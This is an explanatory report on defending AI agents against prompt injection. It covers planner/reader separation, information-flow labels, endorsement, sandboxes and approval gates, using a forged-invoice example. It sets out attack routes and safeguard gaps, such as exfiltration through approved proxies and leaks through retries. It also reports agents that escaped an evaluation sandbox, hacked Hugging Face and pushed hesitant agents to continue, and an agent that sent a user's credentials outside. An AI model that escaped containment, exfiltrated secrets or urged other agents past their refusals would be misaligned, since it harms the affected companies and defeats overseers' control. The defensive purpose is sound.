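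They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that splits each set of tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. The success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to zero, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger attacks that adapt to their target have worked against every leading model in a large public test.

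The protection made the agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost only 13.4 points with CaMeL and another 0.85 with multi-CaMeL, which suggests that better planners anticipate more of what they will need.

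Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In some cases a specialised agent couldn't find records for the requested dates, so it returned records for nearby dates, and the coordinator's program used them as if they were correct. An ordinary agent could have noticed that the dates were wrong.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Some tasks can't be planned until the agent has read something. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. They argue that this shortage makes defences that hold the agent to its first plan look more effective than they are.

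The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 longer tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task's data includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without any defence, but neither it nor any other model completed any with CaMeL. No attacks succeeded with CaMeL either, but that is of little use if the agent can't complete its tasks.

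The zero probably understates what the design can do, though. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL would need extensive rules for each set of tasks. It also sorted the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. Only 12 leave open which action to take. Another 30 leave open a value, such as which item to buy, and 18 specify everything. If that sorting is right, a good planner should be able to write a program for many of the other 48.

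A shopping task in *SecPO* (2026) illustrates the difference. The user asks the agent to check the rating of the running shoes bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, to buy a different pair for no more than $100. *SecPO* presents this as replanning in response to data, but a program could handle it with one condition and a search. The agent knows in advance that it may have to buy shoes, though not which ones. Someone who writes the shop's listings could still influence which pair the program picks.

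*SecPO* instead trains the model to resist injections and leaves it free to replan. The trained model completed 43 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, as many as it did without the training. Such training may be enough when the possible losses are small, but a company with more to lose may accept a less useful agent in return for a firm limit on what the agent can do.

A compromise is possible for at least some tasks where the action isn't fixed in advance. For the office assistant that has to deal with whatever a supplier wants, the planner could write a short program for each of a few categories of email, such as a request for a contract or a corrected address, before the assistant reads any mail. The reader would then sort each email into one of those categories. Willison's exception allows this because the controller can check that the reader's answer is one of the categories. A hostile email could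 still trigger the wrong program, but only one that the planner had already written.

The compromise is only as safe as the most dangerous program on the list. Seip and colleagues argue that a single bit of information from an untrusted source can be enough to make an agent take a harmful action. The company should therefore list only programs that it could tolerate running at the wrong moment. A program that sends a supplier a copy of its own contract might qualify, but one that changes the supplier's bank details wouldn't.

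The payments agent doesn't need the compromise, because its program would hardly change from week to week. The company may not even need a planner model for this job. A programmer could write the few lines once, make sure they take account numbers from the register, and use a language model only to read the invoices.

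## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Even when the planner is separated from the reader, it can still write a payments program that takes the account number from the invoice instead of the company's register, and the interpreter will run it. Information-flow control lets the interpreter refuse that program. The software labels data as it enters the system, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and checks them before a tool acts. Dorothy Denning described this approach for ordinary programs in 1976.

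### Two labels and a check at the tool

A simple system needs two labels. "Untrusted" means that an outsider may have written or altered the data. "Secret" means that outsiders may not see it. Untrusted data threatens integrity (whether the agent does the right thing), and secret data raises questions of confidentiality (who finds out). A value can have both labels or neither:

| Data | Untrusted | Secret |
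|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | No | No |
| The account number on an invoice | Yes | No |
| The supplier ledger | No | Yes |
| A model's comparison of an invoice with the ledger | Yes | Yes |

When the software combines two values, the result gets every label that either of them had. The software can't determine which inputs influenced a language model's answer, so it gives the answer the labels of all of them. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore labeled untrusted, even if it looks harmless.

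Each tool then has a rule about the labels it accepts. To counter the fraudster's two aims, the `pay` tool rejects untrusted account numbers, and `send_email` blocks secret data from being sent outside the company.

When the reader model extracts the new bank details from the forged invoice, the account number inherits the invoice's untrusted label, so `pay` rejects it even if nobody notices anything odd about the number. If an agent without a fixed program follows the hidden instruction and opens the ledger, `send_email` rejects the outside address, because the ledger's text is labelled secret and keeps that label when the model summarises or translates it. A filter that searched outgoing mail for account numbers might miss a translated summary.

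A system can label each value with the set of people who may read it. This is more precise than a single "secret" label, because different people may see different things. When the system combines two values, only people in both sets may read the result. For example, if the clerk and the finance director may read the ledger, and the clerk and a supplier may read a contract, only the clerk may read a note based on both.

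Information can also pass without being copied. Suppose a program deletes a supplier's record whenever an invoice mentions that the supplier has closed. The delete call may contain no text from the invoice, but the invoice still determined whether the deletion happened. The system in *SPA* therefore labels decisions too. Anything the program does in a branch inherits the labels of the branch's condition, and anything in a loop inherits the labels of the list it loops over.

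This strictness would block the payments agent's careful program along with the careless one. The program loops over 40 messages from outsiders, so all 40 payments count as untrusted. Looking up the account in the register doesn't help, because the program searches by the supplier's name, which comes from the invoice, and the result inherits the name's label.

Labels also have to last as long as the data. In an example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, then tells it on Tuesday to pay. If the invoice were fraudulent and its label disappeared overnight, the fraudster's account number would look like the company's own data. SPA saves the label with the value and shows the planner on Tuesday only a description of what it saved.

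### Tags and policies in CaMeL

CaMeL keeps its record of each value's sources and permitted readers in two tags. As *CaMeLoT* explains, the rules that use these tags are short Python functions, which CaMeL calls policies. Before the interpreter executes a tool call, it passes the call, its arguments and their tags to the policy, which returns a decision and a reason. A policy for the payments agent might look like this in simplified form:

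```
policy for pay(account, amount):
    if account comes only from trusted sources:
        allow
    otherwise:
        deny, "The account number came from outside the company."
```

Policies like this can express conditions that a simple ranking of labels can't, such as a rule that a new password must come from the user. But according to *SPA*, the protection depends on somebody writing a correct and complete policy for every tool. SPA instead uses one general rule for all tools, though somebody still has to set the level of trust and secrecy each tool accepts.

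### FIDES and the choice to look

CaMeL's planner never receives the results of its program. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner chooses one step at a time and receives any result that would not add a new label to its conversation. If the payments agent fetched its mail through FIDES, the planner might receive the arrival time of each message, while the software replaced its text with a variable name.

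The planner can still read a hidden value, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted, and the software refuses any later call that requires a trusted decision. The planner can also send the value to a reader model, whose answer is stored as another hidden variable. FIDES can record how much information an answer can carry. An untrusted yes or no carries only one bit, so a company might let it influence an action while still barring free text. Costa and colleagues did not test this option.

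Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded. When FIDES hid data but didn't check tool calls, 21 succeeded, because the planner sometimes read the hidden hostile text. When it also checked tool calls, none did. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but they inspected these and found no violation of the rules.

The checks reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed:

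| Tasks | No label checks | Checks, ordinary planner | Checks, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data let the agent complete many tasks that an ordinary planner failed once it had read something untrusted. It didn't help with travel tasks, because the rules there let most tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text. GPT-4o also handled the variables poorly in those tasks. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the FIDES result for travel from 41% to 68%.

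### Noninterference

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can stop an agent from copying secrets to places where outsiders can see them. Their proof doesn't rule out outsiders inferring something from the agent's choices. For example, if the payments agent chased refunds only when the bank balance was low, a supplier who received a reminder could learn something about the balance. They think preventing this would restrict an agent too much.

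To prove the stronger property, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value, including the conversation with the model, has a label. They wrote the proofs in Lean, which checks them by computer, and the proofs cover the same interpreter that runs the agents.

The property is called noninterference. If we change only the data that an observer isn't allowed to see, what the observer does see should stay the same. A language model's replies vary at random, so the property has to compare probabilities:

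*s*₁ ~ₘ *s*₂ ⟹ *D*ₘ(*s*₁) ⌣ *D*ₘ(*s*₂)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are two starting points, each consisting of a program, its data and a conversation. The symbol ~ₘ means that they look identical to an observer who can see only labels up to level *m*. *D*ₘ gives the probability of each result as that observer sees it. The symbol ⌣ means that the two sets of probabilities could be made equal by letting some of the runs that never finish reach a result. If every run finishes, the probabilities must be identical.

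When the goal is to protect secrets, the observer is an outsider, who would see the same results with the same probabilities if we replaced the supplier ledger with a different one. When the goal is to protect trusted data, the observer sees only trusted values. Replacing a real invoice with a forged one would not change any value that still counted as trusted.

The theorem doesn't assume that the model behaves well or writes sensible code. It does depend on some other conditions:

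- The developer has labelled every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.
- All the data passes through the tracked program. Garby and colleagues simulated their tools inside LLMbda, and they list real external tools as future work.
- The model's reply depends only on the conversation that the software sends it.
- The observer sees results but not how long a run takes.
- Nobody has deliberately relabelled the data in question.

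The formula also allows a small leak through runs that don't finish, including those that a check stops. If each version fails to finish 10% of the time, the probability of any result can differ between versions by at most ten percentage points.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) argues that noninterference is the wrong standard for useful agents. A calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free discloses private data by design, so it violates noninterference even when no one attacks it. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys injected text. The real agent is secure if attackers can't learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one. By this standard, an injected request for a password reset code is unacceptable, but an injected request for the calendar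 is acceptable because an honest meeting request would have revealed the same thing.

This standard can justify much simpler defences than labels. Dongol proves that it is enough, once the agent first reads untrusted text, to permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that attackers don't time the agent's replies. The payments agent could lose `read_file` and `send_email` on opening the inbox and remain almost as useful, and that would protect the ledger. But it can't lose `pay`, and Dongol's theory covers only leaks, not actions that harm the company without revealing anything. An agent that refuses every call would also pass the test, as Dongol points out, so somebody has to measure usefulness separately.

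### Two gaps in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues studied its code and found two ways secret information could spread without its labels.

When a program changes a variable in a branch that depends on a secret, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its old value and its public label. But someone who knows the program can work out from the unchanged value whether the secret condition was true.

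Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s. LLMbda deals with it by stopping any run in which a secret decision is about to change the public conversation. SPA examines both branches before the program starts, labels everything in them, and doesn't let later steps use variables created there.

CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels during a run, but an ordinary loop outside the interpreter starts a new run if the last one failed. Whether a check stops a run may depend on a secret, so each failure can reveal one bit. Most systems accept a one-bit leak, but unlimited retries can leak another bit each time until the whole secret is revealed. CaMeL censors the error messages passed between attempts, which probably helps but doesn't guarantee that the secret stays hidden.

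Garby and colleagues moved the retry loop inside the tracked language. Their agent, Randori, tests its program on simulated data until the program works and only then runs it on the real data. A failed test can't reveal a real secret because it never had access to one.

It is hard to tell how much these gaps matter in practice. CaMeL's planner writes its program before seeing any outside text, so an attack would usually work only if the user's task happened to produce a program with the right structure. No attack succeeded when Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with its policies on. But branches were also a weak point in Dongol's small formal models of CaMeL-style tags. The simplest agent was secure however the model behaved, but information leaked when the plan branched on a tagged answer or when the attacker could see the agent's requests.

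### What the checks cost

The same reruns show what CaMeL's policies cost. Garby and colleagues used AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and ran each three times, for a total of 48 runs without attacks. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't finish, so the totals in the last column differ:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
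| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

With its policies on, CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks, roughly half as many as without them, and the policies stopped only a handful of attacks. Their benefit may be larger than this result suggests, because labels are most useful against attacks that plant a false value in the right place, and AgentDojo has few of those.

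Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off. The difference between 36 and 32 tasks means little, because there were only 16 distinct tasks and the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can make exceptions to them, so the comparison doesn't show that better tracking alone restored the lost tasks.

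In *CaMeLoT*'s tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL also completed 37.5% of the banking tasks (six of 16). So did Costa and colleagues' ordinary planner with label checks, which ran on GPT-4o. The matching results may be partly coincidence, but they suggest that the tasks limit performance more than the model does. Costa and colleagues classified seven of the 16 as tasks in which the agent has to read data before it can decide what to do.

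Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, measured CaMeL on all of AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed 30.0% of the tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues also found a loss of about half, but they compared CaMeL with and without policies, whereas Wen and colleagues compared it with an agent that had no planner and reader split. Wen and colleagues also used a much weaker model, which matters because CaMeL depends on the model writing good programs. Garby and colleagues warn that figures from different papers are only indicative, because the tasks, models, attacks and numbers of repetitions all differ.

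Wen and colleagues' own system, AgentSys, completed 64.4% of the tasks, and 0.78% of attacks against it succeeded. It handles each tool result in a separate worker agent. The main agent specifies in advance which fields the worker should return, such as a name and an email address, and receives only those. Before a worker can use a tool that could change something, another model checks the call against the user's request.

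On these numbers AgentSys easily beats CaMeL, but it doesn't track where values came from. A worker reading the forged invoice could return the fraudster's account number in the right field, and nothing would mark it as untrusted. The main agent could then pay the fraudster, because its own calls don't go through the extra check. AgentSys is therefore much more useful to a company that mainly fears injected instructions than to one that fears false invoices.

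Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to how researchers usually measure these drawbacks. Few companies would let an undefended agent make payments without a person approving each one, so a fair comparison should count the approvals. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks without human help. FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, completed 59.1%. Prudentia gives the planner the rules so that it avoids reading untrusted data unnecessarily.

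This is a good argument about attacks. But it implies that a call that passes the label check needs no human review, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels don't catch a model's ordinary mistakes, such as paying the same invoice twice.

### Endorsement

Some tasks, such as paying invoices, require an agent to act on untrusted data. Endorsement permits this through an explicit, recorded decision to treat the data as trusted for one purpose. In LLMbda, endorsement is a command in the program, so a reviewer can search for every exception. In Randori, the model writes these commands before the agent has read any real data.

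Garby and colleagues turned endorsement off to measure what it restores. The number of completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The affected tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, require the agent to act on what it reads.

Endorsement also allows attacks that the label check would otherwise block, including both successful attacks on Randori. Both came in a task that required the agent to make whatever payment a file described, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, but nothing in LLMbda's basic design prevents a planner from endorsing everything.

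How much it reopens depends on what the company endorses. For each invoice, the payments program could endorse two values after checking them:

- the supplier's name, if it matches an entry in the register
- the amount, if it matches an open order

It would also have to endorse the list of messages so the loop could run. It would never endorse an account number from an invoice, because the register supplies the number. The 40 genuine payments could then go through, provided they matched orders, and the fraudster could at most make the company pay a real supplier for a real order.

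Garby and colleagues describe this kind of limit in terms of information. An attacker who can choose only among *n* permitted values controls at most log₂ *n* bits, so a register of 128 suppliers would give the fraudster seven bits of influence per invoice. That is a useful limit on smuggled instructions, but it doesn't measure harm, because one bit is enough to decide whether a payment goes out.

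Prudentia gives the decision to the user. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, its conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions individually. The user can instead endorse the email first, which covers all ten with one decision.

The saving is real, but the user has to judge the whole email at once. The forged invoice's hidden instruction is invisible to a human reader, so a clerk who endorsed the document would unknowingly endorse the instruction too, and the planner would then read it as trusted text. Endorsing a checked name or amount is much safer than endorsing a document.

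The equivalent decision for secrets is called declassification, or allowing more people to see a piece of data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of Prudentia. They argue that whether private data should be shared depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each disclosure separately. For the payments company, sending one supplier its own bank details might be fine, but declassifying the ledger to allow this would expose everyone else's details.

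### Checking a program before it runs

CaMeL checks labels only when the program reaches a tool call. If line 40 breaks a rule, the agent may already have sent emails or made payments in the first 39 lines. *CaMeLoT* adds an earlier check of the whole program:

1. The software converts the program into a map of every path it could take, and marks values from outside sources as tainted (another word for untrusted).
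2. A model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, tests each rule on every path.
3. If a rule fails, the model checker returns a path that breaks it, and the planner uses this to rewrite the program.
4. If all the rules hold, CaMeL runs the program with its usual checks.

A rule for the payments agent, adapted from one in *CaMeLoT*, would be

**AG**(pay ⟹ ¬(account tainted ∨ amount tainted)).

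**AG** means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids any payment whose account number or amount came from an untrusted source. The check would reject the careless payments program before the agent opened the inbox. It would also reject the careful one, because the amount always comes from an invoice. The company would therefore need to relax the rule for amounts that match an order.

Such rules can also cover a whole run instead of a single call. In *CaMeLoT*'s example, a security agent that opens an incident ticket must eventually resolve it or pass it on. CaMeL can't easily enforce that, because no individual call breaks the rule. The payments company could require the program to check for an earlier payment before making a new one.

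The early check can't replace the later one. It covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo tools that change something, and it can't determine who may read a file if the list of readers isn't known until the program runs. It must also mark a value as tainted whenever it can't be sure, so it sometimes blocks a safe program. The two checks agreed on 59 of the 75 programs that at least one of them blocked or that completed the task.

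Rejecting a safe program at this stage does little harm, since the agent hasn't done anything yet and the planner can try again. The payments company could run the check once, fix any problems, and repeat the check only when somebody edited the program.

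## Sandboxes and what they contain

The checks described so far work because each of the payments agent's tools does one known thing. Many agents also have a tool that runs whatever program the model writes. Suppose the company adds one, `run_script`, so the agent can compare the week's invoices with a bank statement. A script can open the supplier ledger and send it to an outside address without calling `read_file` or `send_email`, so the rules for those tools never apply. To write a rule for `run_script`, the company would have to predict a program's behavior from its text, which is very hard.

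A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process (a running program) can reach. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies permission rules before a command runs, mainly by looking at the command's text. The operating system enforces the sandbox while the command runs, so the limit holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", according to Anthropic's documentation.

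Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains why the company cares about such limits. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, and now such access is routine. Better training has made failures less likely, but one failure could now do more damage.

The same article describes an exercise in which refusals almost always failed. A researcher at the company tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions, one of which was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the theft.

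### Files, processes, network and credentials

The first layer of a sandbox controls access to files. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. By default, commands can read almost everything on the computer, including files that contain passwords, so users have to block access to those files themselves. Commands can't change the files Claude Code loads its settings from, even inside the project folder, because a command could otherwise give itself more access for the next run.

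Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is stricter and can access only the folders the user selects. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

Process isolation, the second layer, keeps a program from interfering with others on the machine. It also has to cover any programs that the first one starts, or a script could escape its limits by launching another.

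The third layer is a network allowlist, a list of the addresses that a process may contact. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to addresses on the list. The list starts empty. The proxy normally checks where a request is going but can't read its encrypted contents, so Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com can let stolen data out.

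Even a very short list of allowed addresses can permit too much. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, and an outside researcher showed that an attacker could use that approved connection to take a user's files. As Anthropic puts it, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company now treats each address on the list as permission to do everything the address makes possible. Its proxy also rejects requests to Anthropic that don't carry the current session's token.

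The file and network layers depend on each other. If the network is open, a program can send out any file it can read. If the file system is open, a program may be able to regain network access by changing the system.

The fourth layer keeps credentials such as passwords and access tokens outside the sandbox. There are several ways to do this:

- In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, secrets are available while the software sets up the environment. The software deletes them before the agent starts, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains.
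- Claude Code can show a command a placeholder instead of the real token. The proxy substitutes the real one when the request leaves for an approved address.
- When Claude Code works in the cloud, it holds only a limited credential for the user's code repository. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a proxy checks what the agent is trying to do, for example that it is changing only the agreed branch of the code. The proxy then adds the real token.

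An agent can't leak a token it has never had, but it can still misuse the token through the proxy, which attaches it to any request that passes the proxy's checks.

### What an attacker would have to break

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the rest of the machine. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls whether a program can open a file or use the network.

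| Type of sandbox | What separates the agent from the machine | What an attacker would have to break |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The machine's kernel refuses certain requests from the agent's commands | The restrictions, or the kernel that enforces them |
| Container | The agent has its own files and list of processes but normally uses the machine's kernel | The container's settings, or the shared kernel |
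| Virtual machine | The agent has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware | Usually the agent's kernel, then the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware |

The categories can overlap. On its chat website, Claude runs code for users in a container with gVisor, which handles most of a program's requests itself instead of passing them to the machine's kernel, so an attacker would have to get through gVisor before reaching the kernel.

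Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest option. Cowork uses one, and two of Cowork's six main protections sit outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent took complete control inside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends virtual machines or similar isolation for developers who run agent-written code, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

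Strong isolation has drawbacks. Cowork's agent originally ran entirely inside the virtual machine, so the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. Companies' security software also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to export a record of events afterwards, which is less useful than watching them live.

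A company probably gains more from examining what its sandbox lets through than from switching to a stronger type of sandbox. In Anthropic's experience, the widely used components, including gVisor and the hypervisors, were dependable, and the part that failed was a proxy Anthropic had written itself.

### Claude Code and Codex

The two coding agents build their local sandboxes from similar parts of the operating system, but their defaults differ:

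| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| Where can commands write? | The project folder, a temporary folder and any added folders | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Can commands use the network? | Only to reach addresses that the user or a classifier has approved | No, unless the user turns it on or approves a command that needs it |
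| What happens when the sandbox blocks a command? | Claude may retry it outside, usually after approval | Codex asks for approval to go outside |
| How can users remove the limits? | Leave the sandbox off, exempt chosen commands or turn off the file layer | Choose a mode called `danger-full-access` |

Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a third coding agent whose sandbox is off by default. Without its sandbox, Claude Code relies on permission rules and approvals. On several paid plans, those approvals now come from a classifier by default.

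When turned on, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools for files and web pages follow permission rules instead, and add-on tool servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. To put everything behind one boundary, a user has to run the entire agent in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandboxing program that Anthropic provides.

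Some settings also interact in ways users may not expect. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default. A rule that approves a command, which a user may have written just to avoid repeated questions, also approves a retry of that command outside the sandbox.

Administrators can close both gaps by requiring the sandbox, making Claude Code stop if the sandbox isn't available, and forbidding retries outside it. Codex has similar controls. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that combine file and network rules, and administrators can limit users to approved profiles.

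Details like these are hard to discover from outside. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document them well enough for others to judge how far to trust the product, but he considers Anthropic's account of its own products a welcome exception.

### A forged invoice in a perfect sandbox

Suppose the company puts the original payments agent and its six tools in a virtual machine with no flaws. The network allowlist contains only the bank, the mail server, the shared drive and the accounts system, all of which the agent needs to do its job. The company sets no other rules.

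The agent can still do everything it did in the unrestricted run. It can send the false payment through the bank and the stolen ledger through the company's mail server, because the bank and the server are both on the list. It can also put the six tools to their worst uses without leaving the sandbox.

A sandbox limits where code runs and what it can reach, while permissions limit what the agent may do through the services it can legitimately reach. A network allowlist can't distinguish a payment to a supplier from a payment to a fraudster, because both requests go to the bank's address. A permission that restricts `pay` to registered accounts can separate the two.

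Permissions also depend on the sandbox once the agent can run code. If the company gives the agent `run_script` and keeps the bank credentials in a file that scripts can read, a script can send instructions straight to the bank, bypassing `pay`, the list of registered accounts and the €120,000 weekly limit. The company should give scripts no network access and keep the bank credentials with the software that executes `pay`, so that the agent can reach the bank only through the permission check.

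One piece of software can also combine the two safeguards. The proxy that checks which branch of code Claude is changing sits at the edge of a sandbox and enforces a permission. A similar proxy between the agent and the bank could check each account number against the company's register.

### An incident in which isolation failed

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability by giving agents difficult security challenges in isolated virtual computers. In July 2026, some of the agents got out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards.

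The agents had no internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service that did. They reached the internet and exchanged messages with one another by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. The service was, in effect, a confused deputy, because it used its own network access on behalf of agents that had none.

The agents were mostly looking for ways to pass the test. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on dozens of its servers. They took full control of at least one and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

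Some agents refused to take part, calling the activity unethical in their written reasoning. Others hesitated, then carried on after another agent told them to go ahead. When many agents share a way out of the sandbox, one agent's refusal protects very little because the others can still use it.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed some unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise how serious it was. They rebuilt the service, and within days the agents had found another way out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was unaware of the attack on Hugging Face during the attack itself. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause.

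OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The company has since made several changes:

- It is moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes.
- It has added network controls meant to ensure that a single compromised service can't open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.
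- It is building automated tests that continually attack its own isolation.
- It requires monitoring of the models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.
- For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also paused some of its training while it made these improvements, but they didn't end the problem. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the company paused training runs of its latest internal model in September after catching an agent using an outside chatbot.

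This incident is stronger evidence against relying on a sandbox than the other accidents of 2026. In AISI's test and the four cases Anthropic investigated, the agents already had internet access, so they had no sandbox to escape from. OpenAI's sandbox failed even though the company had tested it beforehand.

The payments agent is much less likely to attempt anything similar. OpenAI's agents had been told to find and exploit security flaws, and they ran without the usual safeguards. In a later test based on the same challenges, the company found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. But the risk remains in ordinary work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models, given routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes,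 reached outside them in a fifth to a third of cases.

### Whether users keep sandboxes closed

A sandbox also fails if people open it up, and agent makers acknowledge that people have reasons to do so. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new ability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

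Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database software can't connect from inside it, even to an approved address. In both cases, Claude Code's troubleshooting guide suggests running the command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. An exemption for every Docker command is broad because Docker can do so much.

Sandboxing isn't always so burdensome. *Claude Code Sandbox*, a set of developer notes from the software company makandra, recommends the strict mode, which forbids retries outside the sandbox, and says it will probably work for most readers. The notes do describe database access as tricky and point to a shared configuration.

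A sandbox can also save effort. Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay inside the boundary don't need individual approval. That figure doesn't include setup time, but a user who spends an hour configuring the sandbox may well recover it.

Companies can also take the decision away from individual users. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company's own requirements allow Codex to run in read-only or workspace-write mode, but not in unrestricted mode. The network policy allows expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The maintenance remains, but a tired developer can't avoid it by switching off the sandbox.

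The objection is therefore strongest for developers working on their own machines, who constantly need new tools and can change their own settings, though it is unclear how often they open their sandboxes. The objection is much weaker for the payments agent, whose scripts need the invoices and a bank statement but not the network.

Even there, somebody will eventually ask for an exception. If the company starts paying foreign suppliers, for example, the scripts may need exchange rates from a website. The company could add the website to the allowlist, but it would be safer to keep the network closed and have ordinary software download the rates each morning to a file that the scripts can read.

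## Human approval before an action

Rules and sandboxes set in advance what an agent may do, but some decisions are easier to make when they come up. An approval gate holds an action until a person or a separate checker allows it. Like a permission check, it happens at step 3 of the agent loop.

An approval can cover a plan, a single action or a standing rule. If the payments agent submits a plan before any money moves, the clerk sees the 40 invoices it intends to pay. If it asks about a single action, the clerk sees one payment, with its amount and account number. A standing rule, such as "don't ask me about payments under €3,000 to registered suppliers", is effectively a permission, because it covers payments that nobody has seen yet.

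Claude Code offers all three. In its planning mode, the agent explores a project and proposes changes, but normally can't edit source files until the user accepts the proposal. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can then choose whether to also review each edit.

Users tend to write standing rules too broadly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything.

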